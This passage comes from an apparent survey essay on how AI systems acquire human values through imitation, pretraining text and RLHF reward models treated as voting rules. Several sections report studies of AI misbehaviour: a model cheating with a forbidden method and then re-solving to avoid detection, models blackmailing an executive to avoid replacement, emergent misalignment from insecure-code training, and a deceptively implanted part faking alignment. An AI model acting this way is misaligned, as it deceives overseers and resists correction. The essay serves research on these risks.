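The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not play like one rated 2,000 who does. The better players tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so a vote among them would not correct those mistakes.

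Abreu and colleagues point out that copies can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, the most common answer to a legal question may be right even if most people would get it wrong. A copy can also combine facts that no single contributor knew in full. The first benefit is doubtful for values, because the people who write most about a moral question are not necessarily the ones who judge it best.

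### Picking from the better human-like actions

A copy can also perform better than average if it proposes many actions and chooses the one with the highest score. But that action may score highest because of a flaw in the scoring, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a compromise between imitating and maximizing. A quantilizer ranks human-like actions by their estimated value and picks one at random from the best fraction q. It imitates when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer as q approaches zero.

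The method is appealing because it limits expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It keeps only a fraction q of the original probability and scales up what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

Suppose a person would do something catastrophic in one case out of a million, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the catastrophic actions score high enough to fall within the top 1%. The quantilizer then picks one of them with probability 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in 10,000. A maximizer using the same score might pick one every time. If q were one in a million, this worst-case probability would rise to 1, so the bound would give no protection.

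The bound assumes that the starting set of actions is as safe as people are. If an imperfect copy proposes the catastrophic action once in 10,000 cases, the quantilizer may choose it once in 100. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If a catastrophe takes three particular steps and the quantilizer picks each one separately, the risk can grow by a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, which cancels the one-in-a-million margin. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but it only works if the copy predicts whole human plans well. Some actions are also harmless only because people rarely take them. A bank can handle one person withdrawing all their savings, but it would have a problem if a million quantilizers all rated that action highly.

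### Would a very good imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that machines trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then let everyone die. A machine that did both would be easy to tell from a human. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so an advanced imitator would probably not behave this way.

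Cohen and Hutter then answer several objections, which they restate in their own words. Yudkowsky's is that predicting people well takes skill in deciding what to think about, so some part of the machine must make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately, and almost any goal is easier to reach with control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has no reason to consider the outside world. Its choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the machine outputs its prediction, so the simplest account of their effects covers only that calculation.

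Yudkowsky also argues that a machine able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a plan inside a simulation is just numbers in memory until something carries it out. The machine also needs to simulate only ordinary human planning, which is often lazy and rarely involves trying to take over the world.

Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, raised a stranger possibility, which he considers only possibly correct. An ideal predictor would weigh many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings in another universe are producing it. These beings would supply correct data for now, then introduce a few well-timed errors to gain influence over our universe. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. An explanation that picks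 out our world directly is simpler, they argue, so a good predictor should give it more weight.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested that an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible" rather than "achieve it as a human would", because the first idea is simpler. Cohen and Hutter find this implausible because the imitator has to account for all its data. No human has ever seized control of the planet to make sure of achieving a goal, and even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from that.

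The last objection adapts an argument that Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, mainly about systems that learn from rewards. Training might produce a network in which one part has its own goals. That part would imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goals once the system was in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to believe the world continues after the next training step. During training it would also only approve the imitation, which a constant "yes" could do just as well, so training should gradually remove it. They admit that this is not a "knockdown argument", particularly if the same parts of the network handle both the imitation and the approval.

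The opening argument and the reply to Krueger depend most heavily on near-perfect imitation. Both require the copy to stay human-like in situations no human has been in, such as having the means to take over the world. No demonstrations exist for those situations, and Ross and Bagnell's bound gives no guarantee there. The brake light is also a small counterexample to the idea that enough data will make a machine learn the right explanation, because both explanations fitted the data and the network learned the wrong one.

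The replies to Yudkowsky and Christiano depend less on accuracy than on which explanations are simple for a network, and researchers don't understand this well enough to be sure the replies are right. High average accuracy would be weak evidence against Christiano's scenario, since a few errors at the right moments would hardly change the average. The reply to Hubinger depends on details of training that may differ between designs. Maia-2 shows that training can preserve abilities a network doesn't use in a given setting, although the reason was harmless in this case, since Maia-2 needed those abilities to imitate stronger players.

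Still, random errors in imitation don't produce the long series of competent steps in the same direction that taking over the world would require. The failed copies in these experiments fell off tracks and got stuck against walls. So Cohen and Hutter's conclusion seems likely to hold for a system that only imitates single people at roughly human speed. It is weaker for a million fast copies working together, because the group might do things that no individual has done. Cohen and Hutter don't extend it to agents trained to pursue long-term goals, which they consider dangerous, and most current chatbots have had further training on rewards. Avoiding extinction is also a low standard, since a perfect copy of a cruel or careless person would meet it.

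### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A machine might do better than copying people if it could work out what they were trying to do and then do it well. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted, competently pursuing a goal can look the same as pursuing its opposite and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a stronger result in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018).

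A person's behaviour depends on two unknowns, her values and how she turns them into actions. A chess player who gives away her queen and loses may have wanted to win and made a mistake. She may instead have wanted to play exactly the moves she played, and made no mistake. Or she may have wanted to avoid those moves, but always does the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict every move she makes, so watching more of her games can't show which is right.

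Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. The shortest computer program that reproduces the player's behaviour gets barely longer with an added line declaring that every action was exactly what she wanted, so this absurd account is always close to the simplest possible. They argue that the sensible account is probably more complex, because it has to describe both what she wants and how she goes wrong.

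We have more to go on than her moves, since she groans when she sees what she has done and says she wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such evidence helps, but only if we assume that groans indicate mistakes and that people usually mean what they say. These assumptions are reasonable, and people make them about one another almost without noticing, but a machine that starts with only a record of behaviour has to get them from somebody.

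Another reply is to study how the person's brain produces their behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces the behaviour may work nothing like the brain, where some processes evaluate outcomes and others plan. Knowing how those processes work would rule out many absurd accounts of what the person values. We would still have to decide which processes express the person's values, and whether a craving, for example, is one of those values or interferes with them.

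Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports mixed results from testing this on simulated agents. The method needed either some tasks in which the agent's goal was already known or the assumption that the agent was close to rational. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out learning values with no assumptions but does not rule out learning them with modest ones.

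A pure imitator reproduces people's values and mistakes together, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. But anyone who tries to improve on the people being copied has to define what counts as a mistake. Pomerleau did so when he computed the steering for his shifted images, and a quantilizer's designer does so by choosing the score. Lowering the temperature implicitly treats a choice as a mistake if few people make it. This rule works reasonably well for beginners' chess but poorly for moral questions on which a minority has turned out to be right.

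## 2016 to 2026: models trained on human writing

Writing records a far wider range of human judgments than demonstrations do, because people use it to praise, accuse, apologize, give advice and argue about who was in the wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict such text. A model with only this training is called a base model. Any later training, such as on examples of good answers or on people's ratings, is called post-training.

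During training, the model reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the author used. Suppose 100 authors have described somebody handing in a lost wallet, and 70 of them call this honest, 20 call it kind and 10 call it stupid. A model that gives these words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.80, the lowest possible. If it exaggerates the majority view by predicting 90%, 5% and 5%, the average penalty rises to 0.97.

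Next-word prediction is an aggregation rule that rewards a model for preserving disagreement. But it weights people by how much they write, so someone who posts every day has far more influence than someone who posts once a year, and people who never write have none. Developers also decide which websites to include and which pages to throw away.

To predict text well, a model must learn how people evaluate things. The last line of a restaurant review depends on whether the waiter was rude. An accusation usually leads to a denial, an excuse or an apology, depending on what the accused did and who is listening. The model also predicts better if it can work out who is writing, since an animal charity and a hunting forum will finish the same sentence differently. A base model therefore learns many sets of values, along with clues about when each one applies.

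### Prejudices, facts and myths

Research on simpler programs had already shown that text carries evaluations. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured whether a word's vector was closer, on average, to those of pleasant words like "love" or unpleasant words like "filth". Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, which matches what psychologists find when they time people's reactions. Names common among white Americans also came out as more pleasant than names common among Black Americans. An occupation's closeness to female words had a correlation of about 0.9 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. The vectors thus contained a harmless taste, a prejudice and a fact about the labour market, with nothing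 to indicate which was which.

The vectors preserved these associations, but a model can also amplify them. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a program that labels who is doing what in photographs. The cook was a woman in about two-thirds of the training photographs of cooking, but the program labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones.

To measure amplification, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that was more common for each activity in the training data and calculated how much its share grew in the program's predictions. For cooking, the women's share grew by about 17 percentage points. They averaged this growth over all the activities.

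A program can produce such a gap even when it makes the best available guess for each photograph. Suppose the cook's gender is clear in half the photographs, and the program labels those correctly. In the other half the gender is unclear, so the program always picks the likelier answer, a woman. It will then label about 83% of cooks as women. Zhao and colleagues removed 40% to 48% of the amplification, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the program's overall proportions to stay close to those in the training data.

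Text also contains common mistakes. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same type, because they were better at reproducing what people write. People share these errors, so Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect that combining their judgments will remove them.

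Later models score much higher, mainly because of post-training rather than more text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and improved greatly after post-training. High scores on the multiple-choice version are also weaker evidence than they seem. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the question.

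### The argument that values come with the text

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a system might end up with human values even if nobody found a special method for instilling them. Neural networks that learn only to predict their data often form a simple internal representation of a tree. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, which keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops details like the pattern of the bark. If human values are also a natural abstraction, a good predictor will contain a simple representation of them too. He put the chance of this at about 70%.

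Developers would then train the system on feedback about what people want. Feedback is only a proxy for values, but if the system already represents those values, using that representation might be the easiest way to score well. For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how the raters produce it, quirks included. Wentworth gave this step a 10% to 20% chance if the first one succeeded. Multiplying that by his estimate for the first step gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the most likely failure was that the system would become good at appearing to do what people wanted. He has since added that he is surer about the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than about values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

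The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, argues in *Alignment By Default?* (2026) that a language model acquires competence and norms through the same process. In its view, a model can't learn to use the word "promise" well without learning that a promise binds the person who makes it, or learn how threats work without learning how they differ from requests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The Cosmos Institute accepts this in the abstract, but expects systems trained on human writing to be partially aligned. It sees post-training as selecting from behaviour the model has already learned.

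The essay also claims that models fail in recognizably human ways. In rare cases during testing, Anthropic's model Mythos found an answer using a forbidden method, then solved the problem again using a permitted one to avoid detection. The Cosmos Institute compares this behavior to that of professionals under pressure, and says that models inherit humanity's whole moral range, including its worst parts.

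That concession makes the theory hard to test. People have lied, cheated and blackmailed, so almost any failure will have a human parallel. The essay names two findings that would refute it. One is that the way a prompt frames a situation has no effect on how human-like a base model is, but nobody expects that. The other is that post-training could align a system built without human data just as easily, which would be very hard to test. The essay's case therefore depends mostly on the experiments it cites.

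### Predicting what people do in games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with their post-trained counterparts. They gave each model the record of a game up to a person's decision, then measured the probability it assigned to each choice. In one game, players divided a sum of money that lost value every round. In another, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. Across four types of game and 10,050 decisions, the base model predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model did so in 22.

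The result reversed when players had no history to react to. Post-trained models won by 57 to 14 on games played only once, and by 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they were ahead by 61 to 32 in the first round but behind by 82 to 4 in later rounds. So post-training had not simply damaged the models. Shapira and colleagues think it makes them favour the fair and cooperative answers that raters approve of, whereas people who have been cheated often retaliate.

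In theory, a common form of post-training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its rating. If a base model gives forgiveness a probability of 60% and retaliation 40%, and forgiveness gets a factor nine times as large, the probabilities become 93% and 7%, so the training amplifies a preference the base model already had.

The experiment supports the Cosmos Institute's view that post-training selects from a wider range of human behaviour. It is weaker evidence that base models have norms, since it tested prediction, and the base models did well partly because they expected bluffing and revenge. The institute's essay uses "normative" to cover honesty, fairness and helpfulness, but in the one-shot games the word refers to what game theory recommends to a self-interested player, such as betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma. The post-trained models'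 predictions were closer to those recommendations.

The human players were also facing language models, though they didn't know this for certain, and all the models tested were ones anybody can download. The strongest models might behave differently, but general ability seems to help surprisingly little. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which had models predict people's choices in one game from their choices in others, reports an average error of 25.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models, and 27.9 for Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

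### Emotions learned from stories

The essay's other main evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They called each resulting pattern an "emotion vector".

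They then added these patterns to the model's activity while it played an email assistant at a company. In the scenario, the assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. With no pattern added, an early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. The released version rarely blackmails him.

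*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, states that the vectors come from the original text training and that post-training changes when they activate. The evidence is good but slightly indirect, because Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base model and the finished one, assuming that their meaning had not changed. Activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones.

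Critics have questioned how much some of this evidence shows. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of simple word vectors can also identify the emotion in a passage, even when the writer avoids naming it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest is full of words that often appear near "desperate". This weakens the claim that the model must have an abstract concept of desperation, but does not explain why adding the pattern changes the model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that human emotions also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and finds no sign of this in Claude. The case for inherited values requires only that patterns learned from human writing influence behaviour, whether or not the model has real emotions.

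Sofroniew and colleagues had the base model and the finished model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The two models' preferences were very similar, except that the finished model chose misaligned and unsafe activities less often. Many of the model's apparent preferences were therefore in place before post-training, though part of its aversion to causing harm emerged only afterward.

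### A model that can play any character

The emotion vectors respond to anyone's emotions, including those of the user or a character in a novel. This fits the main objection to alignment by default, that a model that can voice any character need not hold any character's values, just as an actor can convincingly play both a saint and a murderer. The Cosmos Institute raises this objection itself, and replies that post-training can build on a model that has absorbed the full range of human conduct. That is true, but the result then depends on which character post-training selects and how firmly.

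The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave evidence for both sides in a talk in December 2025. Evolution could not easily make animals care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models already have concepts of good and bad that training can use. But one model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task was full of repeated, garbled phrases about "illusions" and watchers, which does not suggest a human mind. Carlsmith added that strange motives would make a model dangerous only if the strangeness also appeared in situations where the model could do serious damage.

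A discovery from early 2025 showed how easily training can change a model's character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

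Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intentions the examples imply. In human writing, someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's software is probably malicious in other ways too. A model that has learned this can fit the examples by becoming more like such a person.

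Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, and these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues also produced it with number sequences, often including 666 and 911, that a model had written under instructions to be evil. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reported that training on a misaligned model's number sequences could make another model misaligned, even after a filter had removed numbers with bad associations. This works when the two models share the same starting point. No reader could have found a value in the filtered numbers, so models can also pass on tendencies in ways that don't depend on the meaning of human writing.

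*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow training eroding a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety training. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version, so post-training may still offer some protection.

It is also unclear why a model doesn't just learn to write bad code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarizes an answer from Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that becoming bad in general fits the training examples better than becoming bad in one narrow way, and holds up better when researchers disturb the model slightly. Different training runs also produced the same internal representation of general badness. Experts who had predicted the results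 beforehand did not expect this.

If the character explanation is right, changing what a bad act implies about the character should change the outcome. An Anthropic experiment described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) supports this. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on tasks became misaligned more broadly. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports some success with a different approach, training GPT-4.1 to recognize its own writing. Of the four kinds of preventive training compared, only this one reduced every measure of misalignment.

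Emergent misalignment is good evidence that models learn which kinds of conduct, good or bad, tend to go together in human writing, and equally good evidence that learning this does not ensure that a model behaves well. The effect was almost absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, whereas the Cosmos Institute expects alignment to deepen as models grow. A better understanding of human character seems to strengthen the effect of training on a model's conduct, whether that effect is good or bad.

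### Comparing models' judgments with people's

Finished models also differ from people in ordinary moral judgments. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

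The researchers then reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, so their advice could reverse when the wording changed. People did not show this bias, so the models had added a new bias as well as amplifying a human one. Both also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably came from that training and not from the original text.

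In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values that nobody had intended to teach models. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. A single scale fit the choices of larger models better, which suggests that their preferences were more consistent. American lives ranked below Chinese lives on GPT-4o's scale, and Chinese lives ranked below Pakistani lives. Few of the people who wrote its training text would accept this ranking, and none of its developers asked for it.

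Forcing a choice may have created some of this ranking. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that GPT-4o mostly called the options equal when it was allowed to. A slight leaning that appears only under a forced choice is not much like a human conviction, though it could still matter if a model has to make many such choices.

The choice of contributors also matters for political opinions. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 social groups. The models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of the feedback-trained models gave "approve" a probability of over 99% when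 asked about President Biden. Those models are now old, but Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues in which post-trained models were still much worse than base models at predicting the spread of public opinion. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that ten models agreed with one another far more than people do.

Together, these comparisons suggest that text prediction keeps much of the variety in human judgment and post-training removes a lot of it. Some of the loss is intentional, since few people want a chatbot as likely to be cruel as the average internet user. Other changes were unintended, such as chatbots saying "no" more often.

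### Changing what models read

If models learn how an AI behaves from what people have written about AI, science fiction about murderous computers, and even warnings about dangerous AI, might make them behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small language models from scratch on different material about AI. Each model then answered questions that gave an AI in a difficult situation a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The researchers wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbooks, and based the extra training documents only on the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

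| What the base model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. Adding good examples helped much more than adding bad ones hurt, and helped more than removing discussion of AI. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any text about AIs in difficult situations has not learned how a good one would act.

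These were small models answering two-option questions. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 45% is little evidence of bad character. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple theory of imitation would not predict. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

Anthropic has found a similar effect in much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the Claude 4 models' occasional blackmail, in tests like the one with the email assistant, to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. They concluded that when a model had to act on its own, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name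 other than Claude, as we would expect if its good conduct were tied to the Claude character.

Training the model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar tests only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

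Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that training a model on explanatory documents first can change what it later learns from examples. They trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of America. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that behaviour alone doesn't reveal values, because the documents supply the missing assumption about why someone acts as they do.

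However, language models wrote most of the documents in these experiments, and developers decided what kind of character the documents should portray. The results show that models can acquire values from text, but these values came from the developers' choices rather than from millions of human authors.

They may also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about an imaginary shipping service whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, even when another choice would be more profitable. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

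The models also had trouble with rules they had read about but never practised. After training on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, a model that had read about the charter followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. The imaginary setting and short post-training make this an imperfect guide to commercial models, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods. But the model that had switched to pursuing profit still described the charter accurately and claimed to put rules before profit about as often as the model that followed the charter, so anyone who only talked to the two models would have missed the difference.

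## 2017 to 2026: reward models as a form of voting

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot partly by having people choose between answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a program could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Developers usually treat the choices raters make in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as noisy measurements of quality on one shared scale. But raters often disagree because they want different things. Fitting a single score to their choices then settles the disagreement much as an election would, and the result depends on the voting rule.

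### From paired answers to a trained chatbot

As in the project by Ziegler and colleagues, developers fit a reward model to raters' choices and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Raters now usually compare two answers instead of four, and the reward model is typically a language model altered to output a score instead of text.

To link scores to choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

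chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

The chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the formula. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other comparisons to fit, A's lead is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40, about 0.41 points.

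To keep the chatbot's answers close to the kind that raters saw, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

goal = average score − penalty weight × distance from the starting model

The distance, known as KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed. It grows as the model gives more answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result that perfect training would reach:

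new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(score ÷ penalty weight)

The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters compare every pair equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores that best fit these results. Only the differences between scores matter, so A's score is set to zero.

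| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most raters put A first, so A beats both B and C in a direct vote. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because every rater prefers B to C and the model must fit all of an answer's comparisons with a single score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

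Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an RLHF reward model ranks answers by average win rate if it is trained on unlimited comparisons of random pairs and can give each answer any score. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. The underlying mathematics goes back at least to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in a tournament.

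An advantage of Borda's rule is that it tends to pick compromises, such as B in the example, which is nobody's last choice. But Halpern and colleagues note that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The winner can also depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If developers instead keep C and add three paraphrases of B, which raters like exactly as much as the original, B's average win rate falls to 58% and A wins again. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the mix that developers sample can affect the scores. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

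Unlike GroupLens, Borda's rule lets people gain by lying. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its raters are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose the information is worth 50 points to each of the 20% of users who need it, and wastes one point's worth of time for each of the others. Mentioning the grants would make users 9.2 points better off on average, but 80% of them would vote against it.

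Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Counting how strongly people feel would not always be better, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

### When averaging is reasonable

This criticism assumes that raters have different values. If they are all trying to judge the same thing, such as which of two answers gets a date right, their disagreements are mistakes, and combining their votes should remove many of them for the reason Condorcet gave. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if each rater's judgment equals an answer's true value plus independent noise of the same kind for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers correctly, under mild conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer,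 Freedman and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists better answers to factual questions among the benefits of combining many people's feedback.

Whether it is reasonable to average raters' judgments therefore depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may stand in for the designers, who can overrule any judgment they disagree with. They may provide evidence about a fact, in which case expertise matters and a majority vote can be defensible. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, which requires a representative sample and a fair way of settling disputes.

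A majority vote on what a community finds offensive loses information, because the designers also want to know how opinion is split. Coyne recommends separating the questions that raters answer and handling each according to the raters' role in it.

Many developers treat dissent as noise and, before training, replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A beats two answers and B beats one, so the winner changes from B to A. Neither rule would remove an error that most raters share, such as a preference for flattery.

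### How a unanimous preference can get lost

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) checks reward models against two standard conditions for voting rules. The first is that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the final ranking should place it higher. The second is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it should be the final ranking. The example with A, B and C breaks the second condition, because most raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the reward model puts B first.

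A reward model that could give every answer its own score would at least follow unanimous preferences. Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from features that answers share. Ge and colleagues studied a simple version that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. They proved that fitting it with the Bradley–Terry formula, or a wide range of alternatives, can violate both conditions even when developers know every voter's complete ranking.

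The proof uses two nearly identical answers, one of which every voter prefers. Because the answers are so similar, putting them in the right order barely improves the overall fit. The program sets its weights to fit the other comparisons, and those weights rank the answer every voter prefers below the other.

The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Raters are seldom unanimous, and swapping two nearly identical answers would do little harm. The result matters more as a warning that a voting rule may lose its good properties when a reward model has to generalize. Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that more complex reward models can fail in the same way. They also found that reweighting the comparisons can restore both conditions, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

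### How training enlarges a majority

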